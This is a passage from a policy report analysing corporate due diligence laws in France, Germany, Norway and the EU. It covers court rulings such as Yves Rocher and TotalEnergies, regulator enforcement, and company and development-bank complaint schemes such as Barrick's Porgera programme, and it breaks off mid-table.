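The first ruling on the substance of a vigilance plan came on 5 December 2023. Sud PTT, a postal workers' union, complained that La Poste's plan overlooked the use of undocumented workers by its subsidiaries' subcontractors. The Paris court ordered La Poste to draw up a proper risk map, assess subcontractors in line with it, set up an alert mechanism after working with the unions, and publish a real monitoring system.

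The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against La Poste on 17 June 2025. According to National Law Review's *French Judges Rule on Corporate Duty of Vigilance Obligations* (2025), the judges found that La Poste had described its risks too generally. They held that a risk map must rank risks and take account of their severity, because every later part of the plan depends on the map. They also required La Poste to prove that it had developed its alert mechanism with the unions, which meant sharing information and exchanging proposals beforehand, but La Poste could produce only the slides from one meeting.

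Most of the defects were visible in the plan itself, which helped the union. But none of the four orders awarded the subcontractors' workers any money or required La Poste to drop a particular subcontractor.

In February 2024, two unions sued the state railway company SNCF, which was breaking up its freight subsidiary. They argued that its vigilance plan ignored the resulting job losses and the extra carbon dioxide emissions if goods moved from rail to road. A year later the court dismissed the claim, holding that the unions had not supplied evidence detailed and concrete enough to require a new risk map. The unions had to prove what a reorganisation would do, which is hard because an employer usually knows more about that than its workforce does.

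### Yves Rocher: six workers compensated

*The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, traces the first award of damages to January 2018, when the Turkish union Petrol-İş began recruiting at a cosmetics factory near Istanbul owned by a subsidiary of Yves Rocher. Within a few months, 157 of the 379 workers had joined. The subsidiary contested the union's right to represent them and dismissed 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. More dismissals followed into 2019.

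The parent company commissioned an audit in July 2018 and later joined negotiations, which led to a collective settlement in March 2019 covering 126 dismissed workers. Petrol-İş and two French NGOs, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sent a formal notice in April 2020. They and 34 former employees sued in March 2022, and another 47 joined later. After the group sold its Turkish business in 2024, the claimants dropped their request for a better vigilance plan and kept only their claim for damages.

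On 12 March 2026 the court rejected the claims of 72 of the 81 workers because they had signed the 2019 settlement. By signing it, they had agreed that it satisfied all claims arising from their employment and dismissal, so the court held that they could not seek compensation again for the same harm. Of the remaining nine, one had already won in a Turkish court and two could not show any separate harm that still needed a remedy. The other six each received €5,000 for the violation of their freedom of association and €3,000 for losing their jobs.

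The union received €40,000 and the two NGOs a symbolic euro each, for a total of €88,002 across all the awards. According to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, 80 of the workers had each asked for €70,000, or €5.6 million in all. The six awards to workers come to less than 1 per cent of that.

The 72 workers may well have received something in 2019, and a rule against paying twice for one injury is reasonable. But the court was stricter with them than its reasoning elsewhere might suggest. When Yves Rocher argued that the lawsuit came too late, the court answered that the time limit began to run only in June 2020, because the claimants could not have seen the gaps in the vigilance plans before the company published them. By that reasoning, the workers could not have seen those gaps when they signed away their claims 15 months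 earlier.

### How the court found fault and causation

The court found Yves Rocher at fault because its risk maps for 2017 and 2018 covered suppliers and subcontractors but left out the group's own subsidiaries. The company replied that it had started with the businesses it controlled least. The court accepted that a company may set priorities but held that it may not exclude a whole category named in the law. An audit the company commissioned in 2020 also noted that the plan dealt mainly with the supply chain.

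Causation was harder to establish, because the Constitutional Council had said in 2017 that liability requires a direct causal link, and managers in Turkey had carried out the dismissals. Yves Rocher argued that a better plan would at most have improved the chances of preventing them. The court noted that an audit before the purchase of the Turkish business, in 2012, had warned the parent company that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions, and that reports by international bodies indicated the same. It also found that the parent had the power to intervene, since it had commissioned an audit, changed local management and helped reach a settlement once the dismissals had begun. The court concluded that a proper plan could have prevented the harm.

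Bright and colleagues report that critics think this comes close to presuming causation whenever a plan omits a risk that later materialises. Critics also object to using a company's repairs as evidence against it. Both objections have force. A paragraph about union rights in a document in France would not by itself have stopped a factory manager in Turkey. But under a stricter test, claimants could almost never win damages, because nobody can prove what a company would have done with a warning it never wrote down.

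Under European law, the law of the country where harm occurs normally governs a claim, which here would have meant Turkish law. The court held that the vigilance law protects interests so fundamental to France that it applies anyway. That holding may matter more in the long run to people harmed abroad than the sums awarded. The judgment took effect at once, though Yves Rocher had the right to appeal.

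### TotalEnergies: harm from the use of a product

The central issue in the climate case was emissions that TotalEnergies does not itself produce. In 2024 the group's own operations, including the electricity it bought, emitted 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its Scope 3 emissions, the indirect ones that come mostly from customers burning its oil and gas, were about ten times as high, at 342 million tonnes. The company's vigilance plan covered the emissions from its operations but left Scope 3 emissions to its sustainability report.

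TotalEnergies argued that the law concerns a company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, and does not mention customers. The Paris Court of Justice relied instead on the requirement that the plan address harm "resulting from" the company's activities, which in ordinary language means harm that is a consequence of them. It reasoned that once a company extracts, refines and sells oil, somebody will burn it, and that when and where makes no difference to the climate. The judges cited the UK Supreme Court, which had reasoned the same way about an English oil project in 2024.

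They also cited the company's own publications. TotalEnergies had reported its Scope 3 emissions since 2016, so it could evidently count them. It had also acknowledged in its reports that it could influence them through its investments and its mix of energy products. This undermined its claim that its customers' emissions were beyond its control. Publishing less would not have helped the company much, since European rules now require large companies to disclose such figures.

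On 25 June 2026 the court ordered TotalEnergies to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map within six months, along with measures to address them. It refused most of the claimants' other requests. They had asked for a 37 per cent cut in oil production, or in the emissions linked to it, by 2030 compared with 2010, and for a halt to new fields in which the company had not yet made a final investment decision. The court held that it could not set a target because Parliament had left the choice of measures to companies. It also declined to impose the daily penalty the claimants sought. It postponed a second claim, based on the Civil Code's rules on ecological damage, until it has seen the new plan.

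Both sides presented the ruling as a success. *Victory* (2026), a press release from the lead claimant, Notre Affaire à Tous, announced that TotalEnergies had been "found liable". That goes further than the ruling, in which the court found the company's plan incomplete but dismissed the claims based on the law's article on damages. TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the judges had not told it to produce less oil and gas.

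A month later, TotalEnergies (2026) nevertheless announced an appeal. It argues that climate change is a matter for states, a view the public prosecutor had supported in court. It also says that it does not decide whether motorists drive petrol or electric cars, and warns that the ruling would require manufacturers of cars, aircraft and weapons to control what their customers do. The order remains in force during the appeal (law firm Debevoise, *French Duty of Vigilance Law*, 2026).

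The warning seems overstated. The court relied on the fact that burning is the inevitable and intended use of oil, and that the company could measure and influence the effect. Many products, including AI models, do harm only when certain people use them, and the ruling does not settle what a plan must say about those products.

### How long claimants wait, and what they must prove

| Company | Lawsuit | First ruling on substance | Time between them | Result |
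|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Poste | December 2021 | December 2023 | 2 years | Order to improve the plan |
| SNCF | February 2024 | February 2025 | 1 year | Claim dismissed |
| Yves Rocher | March 2022 | March 2026 | 4 years | €88,002 in damages |
| TotalEnergies (climate) | January 2020 | June 2026 | 6 years 5 months | Order to improve the plan; appeal pending |

The delay is longer if counted from the harm. The Turkish workers lost their jobs in 2018 and waited almost eight years for a judgment. The 2019 settlement covered 21 times as many people and was reached about ten months after the first wave of dismissals. It also preceded the formal notice, so the lawsuit could not have caused it.

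Some of the delay arose because the law was new, rather than because cases under this kind of law are inherently slow. The courts have now answered several of the procedural questions, and the SNCF case took only a year. But claims for damages will probably remain slow, because they require more proof. In June 2023, 26 Ugandans sued TotalEnergies for compensation, alleging that its oil projects had deprived them of land and food. Their case was still pending in March 2026.

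The claimants' main complaint is that the company holds the proof they need. The Yves Rocher workers won on freedom of association because they had unusually good evidence: findings by the Turkish labour authorities, internal company documents, and an audit the parent company had commissioned. They also alleged discrimination against women and dangerous working conditions, but lost on both for lack of corroboration, which does not show that the allegations were false. The main claim might have failed too if no inspector had examined the factory.

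In the La Poste appeal, the judges made the company prove what only it could document, but they did so on one narrow point. Claimants seeking damages still bear the burden of proof.

### The companies' case on legal uncertainty

Companies object that they cannot tell in advance what the law requires. Parliament deliberately kept the text short to give companies flexibility and discourage box-ticking, and the government has never issued a decree filling in the details. No court explained what an adequate risk map looks like until December 2023. Wolters Kluwer also notes the oddity that civil liability is still based on the definition the Constitutional Council found too vague for a fine.

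This argument is weaker for Yves Rocher than for TotalEnergies. The law expressly requires a plan to cover controlled companies, so it was clear without a decree that Yves Rocher's Turkish subsidiary was included. The law does not mention customers, and the public prosecutor read it as TotalEnergies did, so the company's reading was hardly unreasonable. But TotalEnergies faced milder consequences. An order to complete a plan tells a company what is missing and gives it time to comply, so a mistaken reading does it little harm. An award of damages applies the court's reading to past conduct, which makes vagueness a more serious objection.

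### Does a better plan change what a company does?

Legal pressure has led companies to publish or revise their vigilance plans. After associations and local authorities wrote to TotalEnergies in October 2018, its next plan covered climate change for the first time. Yves Rocher filed its overdue plans within about two months of receiving formal notice. Idemia, a French maker of identification technology, agreed to amend its plan in July 2023, a year after rights groups sued it over the collection of biometric data in Kenya.

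There is much less evidence of changes in practice. TotalEnergies said on the day of the ruling that it would complete its plan partly by drawing on its existing sustainability report, so it may try to comply largely by copying text from that report. By 2030, it aims to cut emissions per unit of energy sold by 25 per cent from the 2015 level. Total emissions can rise even if it meets that goal, and the company's own forecast, which the court quotes, has Scope 3 emissions growing from 342 million tonnes to about 400 million by 2030.

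The court could still go further, because it said that it can review whether the measures in a plan are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks, and whether the company carries them out. Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) describes this as judicial review in stages, with the plan first and any stronger measures later. The next stage begins on 21 January 2027, when the case returns to court. The judges will then have to decide whether a plan that identifies a risk of 400 million tonnes a year but proposes little to reduce it satisfies the duty of vigilance.

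## What happens when a regulator enforces a due diligence law?

The French vigilance law works only if somebody is willing to sue. Germany and Norway gave enforcement to a public authority instead, which can investigate a company, order it to change and fine it. An outsider only has to complain, and the authority investigates at public expense. In 2023 this model helped about 150 striking lorry drivers in Germany recover roughly €500,000 in wages. But the authority depends on its government's support, and since September 2025 the German authority has been under government instructions to hold back on enforcement. The European Union has adopted a similar model for all its member states, but an amendment in 2026 narrowed it, and it will not apply until July 2029.

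### What German companies must do

The German Supply Chain Act came into force in January 2023 and applies to companies based in Germany with at least 1,000 employees. In *Exposing Exploitation*, Diekmann (2026) describes these companies' duties as part of a case study of the drivers' strike. A company must look for risks such as forced labour, child labour, dangerous work, unfair pay and interference with unions, and take steps to prevent them. If it finds a violation, it must act at once by ending the violation where it can, working with the supplier on improvements or, if nothing else helps, ending the relationship. As in France, the company must make an effort but is not required to succeed.

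The duty to look for risks generally stops at direct suppliers. For suppliers further down the chain, the company has to act only once it has "substantiated knowledge" of a risk. A complaint can supply that knowledge and so extend the company's duties further down the chain. The same rule gives a company a reason not to investigate its indirect suppliers too closely, because what it learns could oblige it to act.

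People affected can complain through a company's complaint procedure or to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which enforces the Act. Every company must run a procedure or take part in a shared one, though the Act leaves much of the design to the company. BAFA can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, bring in mediators, and impose sanctions on a company that fails to act.

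Complainants have a weak position in this procedure. Diekmann points out that the Act gives affected workers no legal standing of their own and no guaranteed right to learn what became of their complaint. Someone who complains to BAFA is closer to a witness than to the Turkish workers who sued Yves Rocher, who were parties to their case and could argue it before a judge.

### Complaints, checks and fines

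BAFA received 290 complaints in 2024 and carried out 851 checks on its own initiative, according to a Bundestag paper that cites the office's annual report. BAFA found that the large majority of the companies it checked were carrying out their duties well or very well. This finding is about procedures and doesn't measure how many workers were better off.

The paper treats the complaints as a sign of growing trust among people in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to a parliamentary question, also published by the Bundestag, many others never complain partly because companies do not have to disclose their suppliers and BAFA publishes no list of the companies that the Act covers. A seamstress may therefore not know which German company buys her work, or whether the Act applies to it.

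Few of those who do complain seem to get much. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a review of the Act's first two years by the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, concluded that BAFA's complaint procedure provided hardly any effective remedy. Diekmann found BAFA reluctant to impose sanctions. It did have some proceedings to impose fines under way, but in September 2025 it announced that it would end them.

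### The drivers at Gräfenhausen

In the best-known case under the Act, the complainants got their money, though they did far more than complain.

In March and April 2023 about 60 drivers, mostly from Uzbekistan and Georgia, stopped at the Gräfenhausen motorway rest area. They drove for a Polish haulier, formally as self-employed contractors, and said it owed them about €100,000. The haulier sent men in an armoured vehicle, apparently to seize the lorries, and the police stopped them. By the end of April the haulier had paid.

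That summer about 150 drivers gathered at the same place to demand around €500,000 from the same haulier, or about €3,300 each. This time the haulier refused. It may already have been insolvent, so winning a lawsuit against it might have brought the drivers nothing. The German companies whose goods were in the lorries had money, but they had no contract with the drivers or even with the haulier, because they had ordered transport through intermediaries.

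The Road Transport Due Diligence Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, negotiated for the drivers and traced the supply chain to these companies, partly by looking at the cargo. During the first strike, the companies had said they knew nothing of the haulier's conduct, which would have been hard to claim again a few months later. In mid-September the labour minister called for a special review, and some of the drivers went on hunger strike. BAFA contacted the companies, and its president visited the rest area on 25 September. The companies then covered the wages through a church, and the drivers ended their strike on 3 October after ten weeks.

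The parties did not disclose the terms. The haulier, the Mazur Group, claimed to have paid all salaries on time and said the settlement money was not its own, according to *Germany*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's page of reports on the strike. The statement about the settlement money fits Diekmann's account that the German companies paid.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the Act. Diekmann credits the drivers' solidarity, their network of supporters and their strategic use of the law, but her main source is an interview with a representative of the foundation that negotiated for them, who had a stake in that account. The first strike succeeded without BAFA because the haulier could pay. In the second, the haulier would not pay, and the Act gave the drivers grounds to approach companies that otherwise owed them nothing. But the drivers in the second strike also had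 leverage that few people who complain to BAFA have: their strike was larger, it involved a hunger strike, and they were sitting in lorries full of the companies' goods.

After the strike, BAFA opened an inquiry into the haulier's German clients and called a crisis summit for 16 October, according to *Gräfenhausen strikers demonstrate that supply chain accountability is possible through workers’ solidarity*, by the European transport unions' federation, ETF. Yet in 2025 lorry drivers were on strike in Germany again. Most were from Zimbabwe and worked for a Slovakian haulier, and the client at the top of the chain was again a large German company.

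### How a ministry restrained the regulator

Disputes over the Act helped bring down Germany's governing coalition in November 2024, and the next government set out to weaken it. Its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), would abolish the annual report that companies submit to BAFA and leave fewer grounds for fines. The basic duties would stay, as the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) stress in *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*.

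The economy ministry achieved much of what the bill proposed before the Bundestag first debated it in January 2026. On 26 September 2025 the ministry instructed BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). BAFA suspended its review of company reports and said it would end its fine proceedings. In November it switched off the online form for filing the reports, which the Act still required.

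The bill was apparently still pending on 29 June, when a campaign network's entry in the lobby register listed stopping it as an aim (CorA-Netzwerk, *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)*, 2026). Days later the governing coalition agreed on a much larger cut, under which only a few large companies would still have to comply. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) put the number at 150.

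In August, *Pflichten für Unternehmen* (van Rinsum, 2026) reported that BAFA was apparently working at reduced capacity because of staff shortages and orders from above. In *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* (ZDFheute), the public broadcaster ZDF similarly accused the economy ministry of systematically weakening BAFA's checks. According to *Lieferkettengesetz* (Koch, 2026), in December the government was still working on the cutbacks while an alliance of critics called for stricter rules.

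### Norway: a right to ask

Norway's Transparency Act requires larger companies that operate or sell in Norway to carry out due diligence across their supply chains and publish a yearly account of it, according to the legal directory Global Law Experts' *Norwegian Transparency Act 2026, Practical Compliance Checklist for Businesses in Norway*. Anyone may ask a company how it deals with harm to human rights and working conditions, even if they have not suffered any themselves. The company must answer within three weeks, or two months if the request is unusually burdensome.

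This partly solves a problem that defeated claimants in France, where the company held the evidence. A union or journalist can use an answer to work out where to look, and a complainant could use it before a National Contact Point or a court, although the company writes the answer itself.

The consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, enforces the Act alongside its work on advertising and unfair contract terms (Forbrukertilsynet, *Årsrapport 2025*). In 2024 it imposed a fine of 450,000 kroner, about €38,000, on the clothing chain Lager 157 for failing in its duty to give information (Forbrukertilsynet, 2024). This duty is convenient to enforce because a missing or incomplete answer is much easier to prove than a violation in a distant factory.

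The authority can also move quickly. It warned the staffing agency Clockwork Bemanning of a fine on 28 November 2025, received the company's reply on 9 December and imposed the fine on 22 January 2026, according to Forbrukertilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr for brudd på åpenhetsloven* (2026). Those eight weeks exclude the investigation before the warning.

Norway's government, unlike Germany's, wants a stronger regulator. In a consultation paper, it notes that the regulator is finding many extensive breaches of the Transparency Act and of marketing law. It proposes to repeal what remains of a rule under which the regulator first tries to negotiate voluntary compliance.

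### Complaints under the EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) requires every European Union member state to pass a corporate due diligence law and appoint an authority to enforce it. The directive provides two routes for complaints.

The first leads to the company. People who are affected, or reasonably believe they might be, can complain to it, and so can their representatives and the unions of workers in its supply chain. Experienced civil society groups can complain about environmental harm. The company must give reasons for accepting or rejecting a complaint, and complainants can ask to meet its representatives about severe harm. If the complaint is well founded, the law treats the company as having identified the harm, and the company must then act on it. People with information but no complaint of their own can report it anonymously or in confidence. People can go to the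 authority or a court without first using the company's procedure.

The second route is to send the authority a "substantiated concern", which any person or organisation may do if objective circumstances give them reason to believe that a company is breaking the rules. The authority must assess the concern and explain its conclusion. Someone with a legitimate interest can then have a court or another independent body review the authority's actions or failure to act. A complainant has no such right of appeal against a National Contact Point.

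The authority can demand information, carry out inspections, order a company to end a breach and fine it. It can also order a remedy where appropriate, and take interim measures if severe and irreparable harm is imminent. Member states must guarantee that the authority is legally and functionally independent. An instruction like the one BAFA received would be hard to reconcile with that guarantee.

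Despite these powers, companies have only a limited duty to provide a remedy. Much as under the Guiding Principles, a company owes nothing for harm that its business partner alone caused. Under that rule, the German companies at Gräfenhausen might have owed the drivers nothing unless the drivers could show that the companies had helped cause the unpaid wages, for example by paying too little for transport.

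### What the 2026 amendment changed

In February 2026, long before the directive was due to apply, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cut it back.

| Subject | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Other companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
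| When a company must pay damages | A common EU rule | National law decides |
| Lawsuits by unions and NGOs for victims | States had to provide for them | National law decides |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Start | Different dates for different companies | 26 July 2029 for all |

The change lowers the maximum fine and stops states from setting a higher one. Previously, each state had to set its maximum at 5 per cent or more. Now every state must set it at 3 per cent.

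Some protections for claimants survived. If national law makes a company liable for a failure of due diligence, victims have a right to full compensation. They must have at least five years to sue, and the cost of suing must not be prohibitive. If their claim is plausible and the company holds further evidence, a court can order the company to disclose it. This would have helped the workers who lost parts of their case against Yves Rocher for lack of corroboration.

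The amendment also removed a requirement that member states apply their own liability rules to harm abroad, even where another country's law would normally govern the claim. The French court applied French liability rules in the Turkish workers' case on its own reasoning, and other states may still choose to do the same.

States now have less freedom to set stricter rules. They may not impose stricter general duties on how companies identify risks, handle complaints or report. They can still regulate specific products, services or situations more strictly, but not an entire sector.

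### Harm from the use of a product

The directive covers little of what customers do with a product. A company must examine everyone upstream who is involved in making its product or service, but downstream it need only examine partners who distribute, transport or store the product on its behalf. It does not have to examine, for example, how buyers use the petrol or guns it sells.

This leaves much less room than the French law does for a ruling like the one on emissions from TotalEnergies' customers. Claimants could argue that designing a dangerous product is part of a company's own operations, which the directive does cover. No court has ruled on that argument, because the directive does not apply to anyone before 2029. A later section discusses whether the directive covers AI developers.

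### Have these laws changed what companies do?

A good test of the German Act would compare companies just above the threshold of 1,000 employees with similar ones just below it, before and after the Act took effect. It would measure injuries and unpaid wages at their suppliers rather than policies and questionnaires. The evidence from the environment and development group Germanwatch and from the German development ministry is weaker because it relies on what people said in interviews and surveys.

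Germanwatch's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026), produced with the Catholic aid agency Misereor, draws on 21 interviews with experts from unions, associations, companies and civil society between July and December 2025. Those involved in carrying out Germany's Supply Chain Act agreed that years of debate over weakening it had slowed companies down considerably. Companies had cut posts and halted measures in their supply chains because they expected the law to change.

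The sample is small, and both organisations favour strong supply chain laws. Still, if companies dropped staff and measures when they expected a weaker law, the law was probably the reason they had them. This is indirect evidence that the law increased companies' effort, but it doesn't show how much that effort helped anyone.

The development ministry (BMZ) is more positive about the Act than the economy ministry. Its *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)* (2025) cites survey figures in which at least half of large companies reported investing more in human rights and environmental protection because of the Act. Companies have an obvious reason to give that answer, and spending more on due diligence can mean better audits or just more forms. The repeated lorry strikes suggest that at least one industry with well-documented abuses has not changed much, although one industry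 is too little evidence to judge whether the Act has failed.

A company can also reduce its risks by leaving the countries where abuse is common. Its record then improves, but workers there lose its orders and have nobody to bring a claim against. The employer-funded German Economic Institute warned in iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025) that even the softened directive might lead European companies to import less from developing countries. The directive does not yet apply, so this forecast is not evidence that buyers have left.

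The directive is meant to discourage such departures. A company should suspend a supplier only as a last resort, and need not do so if suspension would clearly cause more severe harm. It also faces no penalty merely for staying with a supplier while a corrective plan has a reasonable chance of success. These rules protect suppliers whose problems have come to light, but not a factory that never receives its first order because its country looks risky.

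### Cost against access to justice

The European Union justified its cutbacks mainly as a way to reduce costs. It cited a report on European competitiveness that had called due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". It argued that the law should concentrate on the largest companies because they have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence. New limits on requests for information would also help smaller suppliers, which had no duties under the directive but would have had to fill in their customers' questionnaires.

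Critics answer that the savings left victims worse off. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre argues that the common liability rule in the 2024 text gave more weight to victims' right to a remedy and made the law clearer for everyone, including businesses. Many companies and trade groups had lobbied to remove that rule, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*.

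The case for the cutbacks is strongest on reports and questionnaires, which cost money even if nobody reads them. It is weaker on liability, because a liability rule doesn't itself require paperwork, although fear of lawsuits may lead companies to document more than they need to. The EU's official reason for the change on liability was that member states should decide such matters themselves. Yet in the same amendment the EU stops them from setting their own general due diligence duties, arguing that different national rules create legal uncertainty and needless burdens. That concern applies just as much to liability, since a worker harmed by the same failure may have a claim against a French parent company but none under the German Act.

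The amendment's higher thresholds exempt a company with 3,000 employees from the directive altogether, even though the factories it buys from can be as dangerous as those that supply a company with 6,000. By July 2031, two years after the first companies have to comply, the European Commission must report on whether to bring back the lower thresholds.

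## Do complaint bodies set up by companies and lenders compensate people?

Mining companies, development banks and one social media company have set up their own complaint bodies, often without any law requiring it. Some of these bodies pay people. The Canadian mining company Barrick Gold paid 119 women about $20,000 each through its own programme, whereas French courts have so far awarded damages to six workers under the vigilance law. But development banks' complaint offices seldom secure a remedy. About one complaint in ten has led to commitments that the bank or its client fully carried out. Meta's Oversight Board can restore a deleted post but cannot award money.

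### Why companies judge complaints against themselves

The UN Guiding Principles encouraged companies in 2011 to set up complaint procedures. Drawing on a six-year study, Laplante (2023) found in *The Wild West of Company-Level Grievance Mechanisms* that notably more companies have since done so. She attributes the increase to pressure from sources including lenders, buyers, industry associations, legal settlements and new due diligence laws.

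Companies also have their own reasons to set up complaint bodies. Hearing a complaint at the mine is cheaper than defending a lawsuit abroad, and it can alert managers to a violent guard before he attacks someone else. If the complainant gives up her right to sue in return for payment, the company also knows what the case will cost.

The company that may owe the money decides who can claim, what they must prove and how much they receive. Tyler Giannini, a Harvard law professor who investigated Barrick's programme, called this "an inherent conflict of interest" in *Company's Remedies for Rape in Papua New Guinea Deeply Flawed* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2015). Laplante objects that governments hardly oversee these procedures, even those that deal with rape or killings. Oxfam's guide for businesses (2026) adds that many companies run such procedures mainly to comply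 with rules, and that people don't use procedures they don't trust.

Development banks have a similar conflict of interest. A bank's complaint office examines whether the bank's staff broke its rules when approving or supervising a loan, and a finding that they did can embarrass the bank or cost it money.

### How Barrick's programme at Porgera worked

The Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea opened in 1989, and Barrick was its majority owner and operator from 2006 to 2015. Over many years, guards at the mine raped women from nearby communities, sometimes in gangs. The women had little hope of redress locally, because the courts were weak and some of the police were involved in abuses. After years of pressure from campaigners, Barrick investigated in 2010 and acknowledged the problem. In October 2012 it opened a programme to compensate the women.

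*In Search of Justice* (Jungk 2018) describes how the programme worked. Barrick created a non-profit association to oversee it, with company representatives among the members, and hired an Australian contractor to run it. Each woman who made a claim gave a statement to an officer, who assessed it and passed it to an independent expert. The expert decided whether the claim was eligible and legitimate, and the woman could appeal. A lawyer paid by the programme offered her free advice.

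The programme received 253 claims and found 137 eligible. Five of the eligible claimants died and two stopped taking part, which left 130 entitled to a package. Of these, 119 accepted one and 11 withdrew to pursue a separate settlement.

Each package initially included 20,000 kina in cash, about $8,000. The programme based the amount on the highest awards for sexual violence in Papua New Guinea's courts. It also offered services such as medical care, counselling, school fees and business training, though many of the women later told Jungk they had not received everything promised.

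The designers initially planned to pay no cash, because experts on women's rights warned that male relatives would take it. They changed their minds under pressure from local and international groups, who argued, among other things, that a woman should decide for herself what she needed. Jungk's interviews suggest that relatives did take much of the money, sometimes by force, and that some women ended up worse off than before. Other experts blame the way the programme was run, since it could not keep claims confidential and did not work out a safe payment method with each woman.

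The programme also missed people. To protect the women's privacy, its staff relied on word of mouth rather than advertising. They routinely accepted claims only until May 2013. Jungk reports estimates that dozens of women missed out, including some turned away by officers who wrongly believed that only rape counted. People whom guards had beaten or shot could not claim. By 2018 the company faced about 940 claims of all kinds, although that figure includes duplicates and the 119 women's cases.

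### The waiver and the women with outside lawyers

To receive a package, a woman had to give up her right to sue Barrick anywhere in the world for damages over the assault. She could still bring criminal charges against the guards. The women later said that they had not understood what they were signing and felt they had no choice. The programme's lawyer worked in its office. Barrick had offered to pay for a lawyer of each woman's choice, but none accepted, and it is unclear whether they knew about the offer.

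EarthRights International, an American legal organisation, represented the 11 women who withdrew. As far as it knows, only its clients refused to sign the waiver. In April 2015 it reached a settlement with Barrick that covered these women's claims and others over several deaths. The terms are confidential, but people in Porgera widely report that each woman received 200,000 kina (about $75,000), which would be ten times the cash in the original package.

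When the other 119 women learned of this, they protested. Barrick then paid each of them another 30,000 kina, bringing each woman's total to 50,000 kina, or about $20,000. Barrick Gold's *Barrick response* says the company set the additional amount with the independent experts who oversaw the programme. The women asked for a further 150,000 kina each to match the reported settlement, and the company refused.

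The 11 had lawyers who could credibly threaten to sue, whereas the waiver took that threat away from everyone else. This probably explains the gap better than differences in the assaults do, since the women say they all suffered the same harm. But because the terms are secret, nobody outside the settlement can be sure how much it paid or exactly what for.

Companies defend waivers by arguing that they will pay more readily if a payment ends the matter. A French court enforced a similar agreement when it rejected the claims of 72 Turkish workers against Yves Rocher. When campaigners asked the UN human rights office about Barrick's waiver, it replied that companies should avoid waivers as far as possible, but that no international standard prohibits them. Knuckey and Giannini (2015) go further in *Righting Wrongs?*, calling for a strong presumption against waivers where abuses are grave and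 claimants have few alternatives. They would require the company to prove that the claimants could bargain on more equal terms.

A company can avoid paying twice without a waiver, because a court can deduct an earlier payment from any damages it awards. The company would still owe the difference if the court decided that the earlier payment was too low.

### What the reviewers concluded

Knuckey and Giannini led a three-year investigation by human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard. They concluded that the programme gave many women a remedy they probably would not have got otherwise, and they praised its attention to privacy and its use of outside decision-makers. But Barrick had barely consulted survivors when designing the programme, ignored other kinds of violence and failed to give the women adequate independent legal advice.

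Barrick paid for another review, Enodo Rights' *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016), which judged the design and the payments more favourably. It described the payments as "equitable, even generous, under international law", partly by comparison with awards of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. It also found serious errors in the legal advice, but argued that the waiver had not harmed the women because they had received enough. Barrick cites this review in its defence, while MiningWatch Canada's *Barrick Consultant Delivers Biased Report on Inequitable Remedy Mechanism for Rape Victims* rejects it.

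The reviewers disagree mainly about money. On procedure, even the review that Barrick funded concluded that the claimants did not understand the process and that it did not protect them, and a reviewer paid by the company had little reason to invent that. The comparison with international awards is less convincing as a defence of the waiver. It may show what a tribunal would have ordered, but the women gave up the chance to negotiate, and the 11 with lawyers apparently negotiated much more money.

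Barrick also funded Jungk's study, which she wrote for BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses. She kept editorial control but says the study was not fully independent. She credits the programme with making women in Porgera more aware of their rights and more willing to talk about sexual violence.

### How people complain to a development bank

Development banks lend to governments and companies for projects such as dams, mines and power stations. According to Accountability Counsel (2017), an organisation that helps communities bring complaints, these banks invest more than $700 billion a year, and their complaint offices are often the only place people harmed by the projects can turn to.

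The World Bank created the first of these offices, the Inspection Panel, in 1993, after protests over its support for the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. The Panel's three members examine whether the bank followed its own policies. The Panel's first case concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, and the bank withdrew from the project in 1995. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), created in 1999, handles complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, and its sister agency MIGA, which insures investments.

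Most such offices offer two tracks, as the Accountability Console's *Independent Accountability Mechanisms* explains. In dispute resolution, a mediator helps the community reach an agreement with the company or government behind the project. In a compliance review, investigators check whether the bank followed its own environmental and social rules. If they find it did not, its management usually proposes an action plan, and the office monitors what management does. The CAO offers both tracks. The Inspection Panel was set up only for compliance review, and the World Bank added a separate mediation service in 2020.

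Only dispute resolution directly addresses what the project's operator owes the community. A compliance review examines the bank's conduct, so it can find the bank at fault without establishing anyone's right to compensation.

Accountability Counsel's *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (2025) analyses all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 offices up to 2022 and draws on 45 interviews about 25 cases. It reports that 15 per cent of complaints led to an identifiable commitment, and that in 10 per cent of complaints the commitments were fully completed.

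A chart in Accountability Counsel's *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?* gives slightly lower shares for closed complaints and shows where complaints fail.

| Stage reached | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,897 | 100% |
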